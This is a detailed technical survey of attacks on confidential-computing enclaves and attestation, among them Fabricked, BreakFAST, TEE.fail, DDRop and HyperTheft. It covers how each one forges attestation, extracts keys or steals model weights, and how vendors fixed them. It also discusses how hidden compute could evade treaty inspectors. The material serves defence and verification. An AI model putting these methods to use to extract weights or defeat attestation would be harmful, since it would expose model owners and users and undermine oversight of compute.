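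The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was declared vulnerable in July, and its repository was archived five days later. Edgeless Systems also published an advisory in July about relay attacks on Contrast. In September, Privasys, another affected developer, moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues said the same month that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

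The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on attested connections called SEAT. One proposed standard was withdrawn by its authors in July. A successor still puts attestation in the handshake but adds a second attestation afterwards. Sardar and his colleagues think the second attestation might stop relays, but see no reason to keep the first. The IETF has not endorsed this view. An August version of their draft, *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), had no assigned IETF area director or publication stream. SC Media reports that SEAT is making formal verification part of its standards work.

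Attestation after the handshake can use a secret that only the two ends of that connection share. If an attacker relayed the enclave's report, the report would contain a value from the enclave's connection with the attacker, and the client would see that it did not match its own. Trail of Bits had already recommended a method of this kind for WhatsApp. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, a system that ties attestation to the current connection without changes to the application or its TLS software, and reports tests on Hygon's confidential virtual machines.

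Diversion needs a different remedy, because the compromised machine may be the real endpoint of the connection. *TEE Anchor* has the client check which organisation a machine belongs to, so that an attacker can't substitute a machine from elsewhere. Meta similarly publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in an external log. Neither approach helps if the organisation itself has compromised one of its approved machines.

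### Platforms that stay trusted too long

A verifier also has to know whether the firmware version in a report is still safe, which can change as soon as someone discovers a flaw. The SGX.Fail study of Intel's SGX found that vulnerable platforms stayed marked as trusted for months. Vendors have a reason to delay, because marking a version as unsafe makes every server still running it fail attestation, including those of honest operators waiting for an update.

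Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat old versions as insecure as soon as a patch exists. This is safer for the user but could interrupt the service.

A strict policy works only if the verifier gets the firmware version from a reliable source. WhatsApp's app originally relied on the version the firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. The app now checks the version in AMD's signed certificate, which the firmware cannot forge, and enforces hard-coded minimum versions.

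Even a careful verifier can't reject firmware because of a flaw that nobody has announced. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD in August 2025 about a flaw that let a malicious host forge attestation reports, and published it the following April. Customers had no public warning until then.

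### What else is running in the data centre?

An attestation report covers only one enclave, such as a confidential virtual machine. The host can start a second one on the same server with a different model and no monitoring, and the first cannot detect it. This matters a great deal to an inspector who has to confirm that a company isn't secretly training a powerful model, though it usually doesn't matter to someone who only wants private answers from the first enclave.

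Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs. The company declares that all of them run approved models, but secretly uses 1 per cent of their capacity for something else. Each GPU performs $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second, and a treaty proposed by MIRI has a strict threshold of $10^{24}$ operations in total. The hidden share would reach it in

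$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

Gloria Z's rough figure is 100 days. Both estimates assume that the GPUs run at full speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, the work would take about 289 days. But at full speed, a company could reach the threshold in a year with only about 0.3 per cent of the data centre. If the data centre had 100,000 GPUs, 1 per cent of them could reach it in less than 12 days. An inspector would therefore have to account for almost all the computing power in a large facility.

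Requiring every GPU to attest would help with known chips, but a company could leave other chips off its list or overstate how much work the approved models need. Inspectors could compare the declared work with the building's power use and network traffic, since training and inference have different patterns. They could also repeat a random sample of the declared computations inside enclaves, or give a GPU a timed calculation that uses the weights it is supposed to hold. A GPU without those weights in its memory would finish too late.

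Counters inside the chips could measure the work more precisely, but the CounterSEVeillance attack showed that such counters can also reveal an enclave's secrets. Gloria Z lists full accounting of computing power among the problems that still have no settled design.

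## Which attacks can a malicious host carry out in software?

The attacks in this section need no physical access to the server. The host uses only what an operator normally controls, such as the hypervisor, the boot firmware, the power settings and the timing of interrupts. Vendors say their enclaves keep such a host out, but most exclude side channels from that claim and leave the enclave's developers to defend against them.

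An attack can expose a model's weights by leaking only the key that decrypts them, because the host usually stores the encrypted weights already. Leaking those few hundred bits can therefore be as damaging as reading the enclave's whole memory.

### Speculation and voltage

Processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces stay in its cache. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack used such traces to read data from Intel SGX enclaves. It also recovered attestation keys, which an attacker could have used to sign reports for enclaves that didn't exist. Intel responded with new microcode (low-level code that the processor loads at startup) and replaced the keys. SGX had room for only small models at the time, so the exposure of the attestation keys mattered more than any direct threat to model weights.

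Leaks of this kind still turn up. In February, Intel (2026) fixed six flaws in the TDX module, one of which could expose information to the hypervisor during speculative execution. Intel rated the severity of that flaw 5.6 out of 10.

Plundervolt, published in 2019, also targeted SGX. The host used a software control to lower the processor's voltage until calculations inside the enclave came out wrong. Memory isolation still worked, but a faulty encryption result can reveal the key. The threat to model weights came mainly from exposure of the keys that protect them. Intel fixed the vulnerability with updates that lock the voltage control.

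### Encrypted memory that the host can compare

On AMD SEV-SNP, the host can normally read an enclave's encrypted memory but not decrypt it. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, as in Scalable SGX. A host that keeps reading the same address can therefore tell when the data changes and when an earlier value returns. If a program stores one bit of a key there at each step, the host sees the ciphertext switch between two values and can work out most of the key. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues) calls this a ciphertext side channel and describes how it compromises cryptographic software inside enclaves.

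*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same leak to steal neural networks. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs weights for another network, turns the patterns in the ciphertext into weights for a network that performs the victim model's task. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's structure or have any data that the model would accept as input.

Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached 77 to 97 per cent accuracy on test data. The attack worked on several versions of PyTorch, a common AI library, and on models compiled into standalone programs. The stolen weights could also help an attacker recover training data.

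HyperTheft is the most direct evidence that a host can steal a model from an enclave by watching it run. But it produces a model that behaves like the original, not an exact copy. Test accuracy is also a measure for fairly simple tasks, such as classifying images. Generating the billions of weights in a large language model this way would be far harder, and a rough approximation of such a model might be worth little.

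No single patch closes the ciphertext side channel. Programmers can change the enclave's software so that secrets don't produce repeating patterns, but this is a lot of work for something as large as an AI library. AMD's newest server processors can hide ciphertext from the host if the operator turns that feature on. Intel TDX returns a fixed pattern when the hypervisor tries to read private memory, so this software attack doesn't work on it.

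Even without access to ciphertext, a host can learn a lot from which parts of memory an enclave uses. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered the first-layer weights of a small network in SGX in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*. They exploited activation functions, the simple calculations applied to each layer's output, whose memory accesses can depend on the numbers they process.

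TDX has a similar weakness. Research from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google found that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from confidential virtual machines. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) with its usual advice to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. A customer who has moved existing software into TDX unchanged probably hasn't followed this advice.

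### Discarded writes and unwanted interrupts

CacheWarp (2023) attacked the integrity of memory on AMD processors. A processor keeps recent changes in its cache before copying them to main memory. The host could make the processor discard some of those changes, so the virtual machine continued with old values. In one demonstration, this left a user's identity number at zero, the administrator's number, so the program skipped its password check. An attacker who logs in as administrator can read the files that contain the model's weights.

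AMD fixed CacheWarp on its third-generation EPYC server processors with new microcode, and the next generation was not vulnerable. A later flaw had a similar effect. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, a hypervisor could change an internal processor setting and corrupt the stack pointer, which tracks where a program keeps its temporary data. AMD has released fixes for this flaw too.

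Heckler (2024) affected SEV-SNP and TDX. A hypervisor has to send interrupts to a virtual machine, for example to tell it that data has arrived from the network. Some interrupts also make the operating system run code that changes a program's values. The researchers got past login checks by sending these interrupts at chosen moments. The fix was largely a change to the Linux kernel, so customers had to update the software inside their enclaves.

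A host can also use interrupts to single-step an enclave, interrupting it after every instruction and taking a measurement each time. This makes side channels much more precise. The TDX module includes a detector for this, but TDXdown, which SecurityWeek covered in October 2024, defeated it by slowing the processor so that the interrupts no longer looked too frequent. The researchers used the attack to recover signing keys, so it is only indirectly relevant to model weights.

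Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a bypass of its defence against single-stepping, CVE-2024-27457 (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities), among the flaws Intel has dealt with. But *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) cites a second attack on TDX, TDXploit, alongside TDXdown. Detecting single-stepping seems harder than preventing the host from reading memory, because the host has legitimate reasons to interrupt a virtual machine.

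### Errors in Intel's trusted module

In mid-2025, Swidowski and colleagues at Google examined version 1.5 of the TDX module together with Intel. This version supports live migration, which means moving a running virtual machine to another server. Cloud companies do this when they need to repair or update a machine. Live migration and another new feature added 34,862 lines of code to software that every TDX customer has to trust.

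The team found one flaw that let a hypervisor take over a virtual machine completely and four that leaked the module's own memory. The most serious, CVE-2025-30513, was in how the receiving server imports a virtual machine's settings. The module checked each setting as it arrived, but the host could interrupt the import and change a setting that had already passed. This allowed the host to turn on debug mode, which lets it read the virtual machine's memory.

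The host could do this with a single server by starting a migration, never finishing it, and continuing to read the original virtual machine's memory as it ran. That would expose model weights, prompts and any keys in the CPU enclave. As SecurityWeek reported, a migration can happen at any point in a virtual machine's life, so a successful attestation at startup did not rule out a later attack.

The flaw affected only virtual machines that allowed migration. The attestation report shows this setting, and Google advised customers to reject migratable machines until the fix was in place. Intel rated the flaw 8.4 out of 10 and fixed it in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module, depending on the processor. Google found no evidence that anyone had used any of the five flaws against its customers.

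Outside review helps, but it does not find everything. In an earlier four-month study, Intel and Microsoft had also concentrated on live migration and other new features, and examined 29 possible lines of attack. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced three more flaws in the TDX module, which its own employees had found. They affect versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16, so servers that had installed only the February fixes needed another update.

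On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed a separate flaw in how some Xeon 6 processors handle overlapping ranges of protected memory. Google applied the August updates to its own servers. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe the combined effect of the flaws these updates fix as serious, because a host could bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory.

### Fabricked: an access table that never gets set up

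AMD builds its server processors from several small chips, joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric. Part of this network, the Data Fabric, routes each request to memory or to a device such as a network card. The right settings depend on the motherboard, so the motherboard's boot firmware configures some of them each time the server starts. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted because the cloud provider controls it. AMD's security processor is supposed to ensure that the resulting settings are safe.

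*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that two weaknesses together defeat this arrangement. First, the security processor relies on the firmware to request a lock on the routing settings and never checks that the lock is on. Malicious firmware can therefore leave the settings unlocked, which lets the hypervisor change them.

The second weakness is that when the security processor itself writes to memory, the Data Fabric checks the routing rules for devices before those for memory. The host can change the device rules, so it can divert these writes away from memory without touching the memory rules, which AMD does protect.

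When the security processor enables SEV-SNP, it fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records page ownership. During a Fabricked attack, those writes never reach the table, so it keeps whatever contents the hypervisor put there, but the security processor still reports success. The table's own entries protect it from changes, so a host that controls its initial contents can keep editing it.

Schlüter and colleagues used this control in two ways. In the first, they switched on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which let the host read and write all of its memory. The debug setting is encrypted, but nothing apart from the Reverse Map Table stops the host from overwriting it. A random change to the ciphertext has an even chance of flipping the right bit, so the expected number of attempts is

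$$\frac{1}{0.5} = 2$$

In 1,006 trials the average was 1.97, and the attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average. It always succeeded in the end, and the virtual machine could not detect the failed attempts.

Second, the researchers used the attack to forge attestation. The security processor measures a virtual machine once, at launch, and stores the result in memory that the Reverse Map Table is meant to protect. The researchers started a modified virtual machine and replaced its stored measurement with that of an approved one. In every attempt, the security processor then issued a validly signed report containing the false measurement.

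Either method would expose a model's weights. Debug mode lets the host read them from the CPU enclave's memory. A forged report can cause the owner's key broker to send the decryption key to software that the host wrote.

### Which processors, and how good is the patch?

Schlüter and colleagues tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's newest generation, Zen 5. They had no suitable motherboard for older generations and did not risk damaging a rented cloud server by replacing its firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series, which use Zen 3 and Zen 4. Owners of these older processors should assume they need the update.

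AMD rates the flaw at 5.9 out of 10, a score based on damage to integrity but no loss of confidentiality. This is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads all of a virtual machine's memory, so the score is a poor guide for someone protecting model weights. Google Cloud also rates the severity as medium, but says that the flaw compromises both integrity and confidentiality.

The patch is new firmware, and AMD lists the minimum version that an attestation report should show for each processor series. A chip running old firmware can't sign a report as if it were up to date, so a verifier can reject vulnerable servers by enforcing the new minimum. Verifiers that still accept older versions remain exposed to forged reports.

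The attack matters because SEV-SNP is designed to protect customers even from someone who can replace a server's firmware, and AMD states in its own documents that the boot firmware need not be trusted. Some readers of Tom's Hardware questioned the attack's importance because such a person already controls the machine, which is a fair point about ordinary servers.

The objection is stronger when the attacker is an outside intruder. Many motherboards accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, which would make Fabricked difficult for a hacker who has broken into the hypervisor. This requirement would do little to stop a large cloud company, because such companies often have their own motherboards made.

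### BreakFAST and the security processor's privileges

Besides Fabricked, a malicious hypervisor could exploit CVE-2025-0033, a flaw that let it corrupt the Reverse Map Table while the security processor was setting it up. Cybersecurity Help's *Race condition in certain AMD processors* (2025) reported the flaw in October 2025. An update was available.

In May 2026 Giersfeld and colleagues published BreakFAST, which also misuses the Infinity Fabric. The host redirects the security processor's writes, which disappear in Fabricked, to hardware settings that the host isn't allowed to change itself. The hardware accepts the changes because the security processor has the highest privileges on the chip. The researchers used this to switch off the check that stops devices from reading enclave memory. As in Fabricked, they could also turn on debug mode and forge attestation reports.

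The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and always worked. *BreakFAST* (2026), the researchers' online summary, reports that it succeeded on both Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors and required only control of the hypervisor. It is therefore a more realistic threat than Fabricked when the intruder cannot replace the boot firmware.

AMD assigned the attack two CVE numbers, with scores of 8.5 and 5.9, and its bulletin lists apparently the same firmware packages that fixed Fabricked (AMD, 2026). In September 2026, AMD removed from the bulletin the version numbers that customers could look for in attestation reports. The fixes are still available, but customers now have less information to confirm remotely that they are installed.

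Giersfeld and colleagues suggest narrow fixes for each weakness and also argue for changes to the design. For example, the security processor could stop using its full privileges for operations that don't need them. This would limit the damage from the next routing error, which seems worthwhile given how little of the Infinity Fabric is publicly documented.

### What this means for models on GPUs

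All the attacks described so far begin on the CPU, and none of them breaks the GPU's isolation. A host that can read the CPU enclave's memory can still steal the weights, because they pass through that memory unencrypted on their way to the GPU. It can also take the keys that encrypt the connection between the two processors.

Some systems use an ordinary GPU and keep only part of the model in a CPU enclave. The enclave disguises the data before the GPU sees it. In a simplified version, the enclave adds random noise $r$ to its data $x$, the GPU multiplies the sum by the weights $W$, and the enclave removes the effect of the noise:

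$$Wx = W(x + r) - Wr$$

Calculating $Wr$ in advance saves time, but designers may be tempted to reuse the same noise. If two messages contain the same $r$, subtracting one from the other cancels the noise.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that reusing secrets in this way breaks a family of designs. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also scaled to models with 405 billion parameters. A second attack bypassed the checks that some systems use to detect wrong answers from the GPU.

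This is a stronger result for large language models than HyperTheft, but it concerns a mistake in the cryptography of these partial designs. The weights can leak even when the enclave hardware works perfectly, so a processor update would not help. Designers have to stop reusing the secrets or put the whole model inside protected hardware.

### How long customers go without a warning

Researchers normally tell the vendor first and publish once a fix exists. The table gives the dates for seven of the attacks above.

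| Attack | Designs affected | Reported to the vendor | Fix | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | SGX | January 2018 | By August 2018 | August 2018 |
| Plundervolt | SGX | June 2019 | December 2019 | December 2019 |
| CacheWarp | SEV, including SEV-SNP | April 2023 | By November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Heckler | SEV-SNP and TDX | September 2023 | From December 2023, in Linux | April 2024 |
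| TDX migration flaw | TDX | Mid-2025 | By February 2026 | 10 February 2026 |
| Fabricked | SEV-SNP | 3 August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | SEV-SNP | 26 September 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 12 May 2026 |

The dates given for Fabricked and BreakFAST are when AMD released the main server fixes to manufacturers. Manufacturers then had to build their own updates and cloud companies had to install them, so many servers will have been protected later. Fixes for some embedded versions of the same processors did not come until 2026.

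Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers must hear about a flaw before their customers do, because they have to install the patches, yet confidential computing treats the provider as a possible attacker. Firmware that fixed the flaw behind Fabricked was in circulation for four months before the public announcement. During that time, a dishonest provider could in principle have studied the new firmware, worked out what it changed, and attacked customers who did not yet know to reject the old version.

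## What can an attacker with physical access to the server do?

Firmware and microcode updates fixed most of the software attacks, but they can't protect the wires outside the processor. A server's main memory sits on modules plugged into sockets. The processor exchanges data with them over the memory bus, a set of wires that anyone who opens the case can reach. The processor encrypts the data but not the addresses and commands sent with it. An attacker can access this traffic by placing an interposer between the processor and a memory module.

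A passive interposer only reads the traffic, which threatens confidentiality. It changes nothing, so the enclave has nothing to detect. An active interposer alters the traffic, for example by sending data to the wrong place or dropping it. This threatens integrity and freshness, and sometimes lets an attacker take over an enclave completely. Active attacks are usually harder because the device has to interfere at exactly the right moment and a mistake could crash the server.

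*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an early attack that watched the memory bus to record which addresses an Intel SGX enclave used. Chuang, Seto and colleagues put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000 in *Poster*, their 2026 conference summary of a later attack called TEE.fail. They note that projects built on enclaves often dismissed physical attacks as needing expensive equipment and laboratory conditions.

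### Two cheap attacks on DDR4 memory

In autumn 2025, two research groups showed that much cheaper equipment could be used to attack servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is passive and costs about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). It targets data that can take only a few possible values. The attacker builds a dictionary that pairs each value with its ciphertext, then looks up the ciphertexts that cross the memory bus. Intel accepts that an attacker could obtain SGX attestation keys this way.

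Battering RAM is an active attack, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, that costs less than $50. It makes two addresses point to the same location in memory. Intel's firmware checks for this aliasing at startup, but Battering RAM creates its aliases after the check has passed. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

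On Scalable SGX, Battering RAM let the researchers read and write any enclave's memory. All enclaves on such a server share one memory key, so data from one enclave can decrypt correctly in another if the attacker restores it at the same address. The result on AMD SEV-SNP was narrower, and Keysight lists falsified attestation but not free access to memory. The difference is probably because SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key.

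### How TEE.fail reads a key from encrypted traffic

In October 2025 Chuang and colleagues, including the WireTap researchers, extended the passive attack to DDR5. They say a hobbyist could build their device for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

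The attacker also needs control of the operating system, both to steer the important data to the right memory module and to control when the enclave runs. The steering is necessary because the device monitors only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to run SGX or TDX. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes a report that the whole attack takes three minutes.

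TEE.fail uses the repeating ciphertexts of AES-XTS to recover a signing key. To sign a message with an elliptic-curve key, a program picks a secret random number $k$ and multiplies a public point on the curve by it. To speed up the multiplication, the program first prepares a table of $2^w$ multiples of that point. It then splits $k$ into $w$-bit pieces and looks up one table entry for each piece. If $w$ is 4, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit $k$ takes 64 lookups.

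The attacker learns which ciphertext corresponds to which table entry, then watches the program sign something. Each lookup reveals another piece of $k$. In the common signature scheme ECDSA, the private key $d$ then follows from a single signature:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - z) \bmod n$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are the two numbers in the signature, $z$ comes from the hash of the signed message, and $n$ is a fixed number for the curve. Everything on the right except $k$ is normally public.

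An attacker can steal secrets even from a program that has no bugs. On AMD hardware, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, meaning its timing and memory accesses did not depend on the secret. Intel recommends this precaution against side channels, but it does not stop encrypted values from repeating. AMD's newer option to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor didn't help either, because the interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires.

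The most damaging attack broke Intel's attestation. An Intel enclave on each server holds the provisioning certification key, which certifies the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine whose status was "UpToDate", Intel's label for a platform with no missing security updates. With it they could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for any SGX or TDX enclave, including ones that did not exist. Even a verifier that required the latest firmware would have accepted these reports.

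### A GPU report from somebody else's computer

Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU. They used dstack, Phala Network's software for running applications in Intel TDX. With the stolen Intel key, they could claim that an ordinary computer was a TDX enclave, and they presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one that hosted programming notebooks and one that was a front end for a language model, passed both checks while running with no enclave.

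The NVIDIA report was genuine, but it only showed that a GPU somewhere was in confidential mode. Because the CPU's report was forged, no enclave had checked that this GPU was attached to the same machine. A user of the language model would have seen two reports that appeared valid and then sent prompts to a machine whose owner could read them.

Linking the two reports by putting a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's, as Omega does, would not have prevented this, because an attacker with the stolen key can put any hash in the CPU's report. The CPU's attestation key is therefore the weak point of the combined system.

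### Why one stolen key can matter beyond one machine

An attacker who reads an enclave's memory gets the data on that server. A stolen attestation key is more useful because it can be used away from the server it came from. The attacker could extract the key from a second-hand server at home, then pose as an enclave to any verifier that accepts every processor Intel has certified. If that verifier is a key broker, it may release the key that decrypts a model's weights, even though the attacker has never had physical access to the model owner's servers. Intel can revoke the certificate, but only after it learns of the theft.

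Many blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server as long as it passes attestation. BuilderNet assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain inside TDX. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without being noticed.

In a second network, Secret, every validating server's enclave holds the same master key. The researchers monitored one server's memory, extracted its enclave's private key, and used that key to obtain the master key. They did not use a stolen attestation key, so better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have prevented this attack.

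A company that runs one model on many servers takes a similar risk if each of them receives the same weight key. If an attacker has a probability $p$ of breaking any one server, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting the key from at least one of $N$ servers is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent and there are 100 servers, this is about 63 per cent. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but more servers still give an attacker more places to try.

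Attestation secrets can also leak without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation key on AMD's Zen 3 EPYC Milan processors. With this secret, an attacker could in principle sign reports for a firmware version that the chip isn't running.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, is an active attack on DDR5 memory. DDR5's current design makes the aliasing used in Battering RAM impractical. DDRop instead makes the memory module discard a write and hides the resulting error from the processor. The processor later reads the old data as if it were new, because Intel TDX, Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP do not check that data read from memory is the latest version written.

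In a batch of ten, the parts for each device cost $159, excluding labour and development. Someone has to visit the server once to fit the device, which takes minutes. The rest of the attack runs in software. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and boot firmware, which confidential computing normally assumes an attacker can do. The attack does not require a flaw in the victim's virtual machine.

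The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers claim DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas TEE.fail only read data. The team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, has released the board designs and attack code, so others can now repeat the work.

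On TDX, DDRop targets the encrypted page tables. When the hypervisor requests a new page for these tables, the TDX module first fills it with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page keeps entries that the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's confidential virtual machine can then map its own memory to any physical address on the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time.

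What the attacker can do next depends on whether the operator has set TDX to logical integrity or to the stronger cryptographic integrity.

| Result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt another customer's virtual machine | Yes | No |
| Turn on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine and copy its memory | Yes | No |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

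With logical integrity, the attacker can overwrite the control data of another virtual machine, including its debug setting. As in Fabricked, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of turning on debug mode, so the chance of success within five attempts is about 97 per cent. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in readable form, including any model weights or keys in it. The attacker then restores the original control data, and the victim keeps running with an attestation that looks the same as before.

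Cryptographic integrity stops this because it detects changes made under another virtual machine's key, but it accepts old data that the same virtual machine wrote. An attacker can therefore launch a virtual machine with a backdoor and use DDRop to replace its recorded measurement with that of an approved program. When the virtual machine requests an attestation report, the TDX module issues a valid report containing the false measurement.

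The stronger mode is worth turning on because it protects virtual machines that are already running. It gives less protection to a model owner who is about to release a key, because the broker may send the key to the attacker's virtual machine, and users may send their prompts there too. Unlike a key stolen with TEE.fail, this forgery works only on a server with the device installed.

DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues say it can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. Fabricked, however, forged AMD attestation reports without any physical device, so AMD's attestation can't be assumed safe in general. AMD could fix Fabricked with firmware, whereas SC Media reports that no simple software patch is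 possible for DDRop.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD acknowledge the DDRop findings but say the attack falls outside their threat models because it needs physical access. They gave the same answer to the earlier attacks. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that there would be no mitigation for TEE.fail. It replied similarly to De Meulemeester and other researchers in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and later said that TEE.fail had not changed its position.

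The vendors' answer is consistent with their technical documents. Intel described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, four years before these attacks. Vendors also have to exclude some attacks, and a cloud company can guard a building more easily than a chip designer can secure an exposed memory bus.

De Meulemeester and colleagues respond that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list three ways that an attacker might get access:

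- Technicians, system administrators or contractors may be able to reach the server racks.
- Someone may plant an interposer or swap in a modified memory module during shipping or installation.
- A government or law enforcement agency may compel the operator to provide access.

The third is especially awkward for the vendors' position, because even an honest operator with excellent security may have no choice. It also matters for a customer in one country who rents servers in another.

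*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises both chip vendors and the companies that build on their products for exaggerated promises. Chuang and colleagues complain more specifically that nobody is responsible for physical security when a service lets any certified processor join, regardless of where it is. The chip vendor relies on the operator to secure the building, while the service uses the chip so that it doesn't have to trust the operator.

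The exclusion matters little to a company worried about remote intruders in a large cloud, or about administrators who cannot enter the data centre, but it matters much more to a customer who distrusts the provider itself. These attacks also cost little, so it is harder to treat them as a problem only for the targets of intelligence agencies. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that attacks on memory generally require less of an attacker than fault injection, which means disturbing a chip to make it miscalculate.

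### Which remedies help?

Locked racks, cameras and supervised repairs make it harder to install an interposer, and a large cloud company probably has most of these. But DDRop needs only one short visit, so the operator has to control every visit and inspect new or repaired memory modules. The customer usually cannot check any of this. Physical security therefore works best against outsiders and junior staff, and does little against the operator's management or a government order.

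Requiring proof of a server's location is a defence against attackers who run the machine at home. Chuang and colleagues say that, after they disclosed TEE.fail, several blockchain services began adding checks that a server is in a secure cloud facility. A stricter option is to accept only listed processors in known buildings. This would block keys stolen from unlisted processors, and a model owner with a fixed set of servers could adopt it fairly easily. It would not help if someone fitted an interposer to a listed server.

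Checks at startup can catch a memory module that misreports its addresses from the beginning, but Battering RAM becomes active only after those checks finish. DDRop doesn't use aliases, so checking for them wouldn't detect it. The earlier DDR5 devices slowed the memory bus, which an operator might have noticed, but DDRop runs at full speed.

Intel recommends cryptographic integrity as extra protection against aliasing. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. But it does not prevent DDRop's false measurements or protect against an observer who looks for repeated ciphertext.

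Tamper-resistant hardware is another possible defense. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a new line of AMD's Versal chips, which customers can reconfigure. A second layer of silicon covers the back of each chip and monitors for physical attacks, and the chip won't start if someone removes that layer. AMD does not expect samples until the second half of 2027 and says the chips are not tamper-proof. They are also not server processors, and protecting the silicon would leave the memory bus exposed. For older chips in high-risk settings, AMD has suggested enclosures that respond to tampering. An enclosure around both the processor and the memory modules would help protect the bus too, but it would make repairs harder.

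A lasting fix has to change how the processor protects memory. Stopping TEE.fail requires ciphertext that changes even when the same data is written to the same address again. To stop DDRop, the processor must be able to detect whether it is reading the latest version of the data. The counters in the original SGX served both purposes, but Intel dropped them to protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update, so they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

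*SecDDR* (2022), a research proposal, would restore some of this protection by adding a little security logic to the memory modules instead of using a large tree of counters. The processor and the module agree on a new key whenever the server powers up or someone replaces a module, and use it to authenticate the traffic between them. A missing or repeated write should then cause a later check to fail.

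SecDDR would still let an observer see command types and the flow of traffic. It would also require new processors and memory modules, and a certificate authority to vouch for each module. The memory manufacturer could be that authority, but customers would then have to trust it as well as the processor manufacturer.

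## How can enclaves from several vendors be combined?

Many of the attacks described so far work on one vendor's enclaves but not on another's, so it may help to spread a secret across enclaves from several vendors. This can make the secret much safer or less safe, depending on how the owner spreads it.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking each of three enclave designs in a given year. The figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the three breaks are independent, which real ones may not be. The owner can split the secret $s$ into three shares by choosing two random strings, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and computing the third share as $s \oplus r_1 \oplus r_2$. Combining all three gives back $s$, while any two look like random data. The attacker then has to break all three designs, and the chance of that is

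$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

If the owner instead puts a complete copy of the secret in each enclave, a single break is enough:

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^3 = 0.271$$

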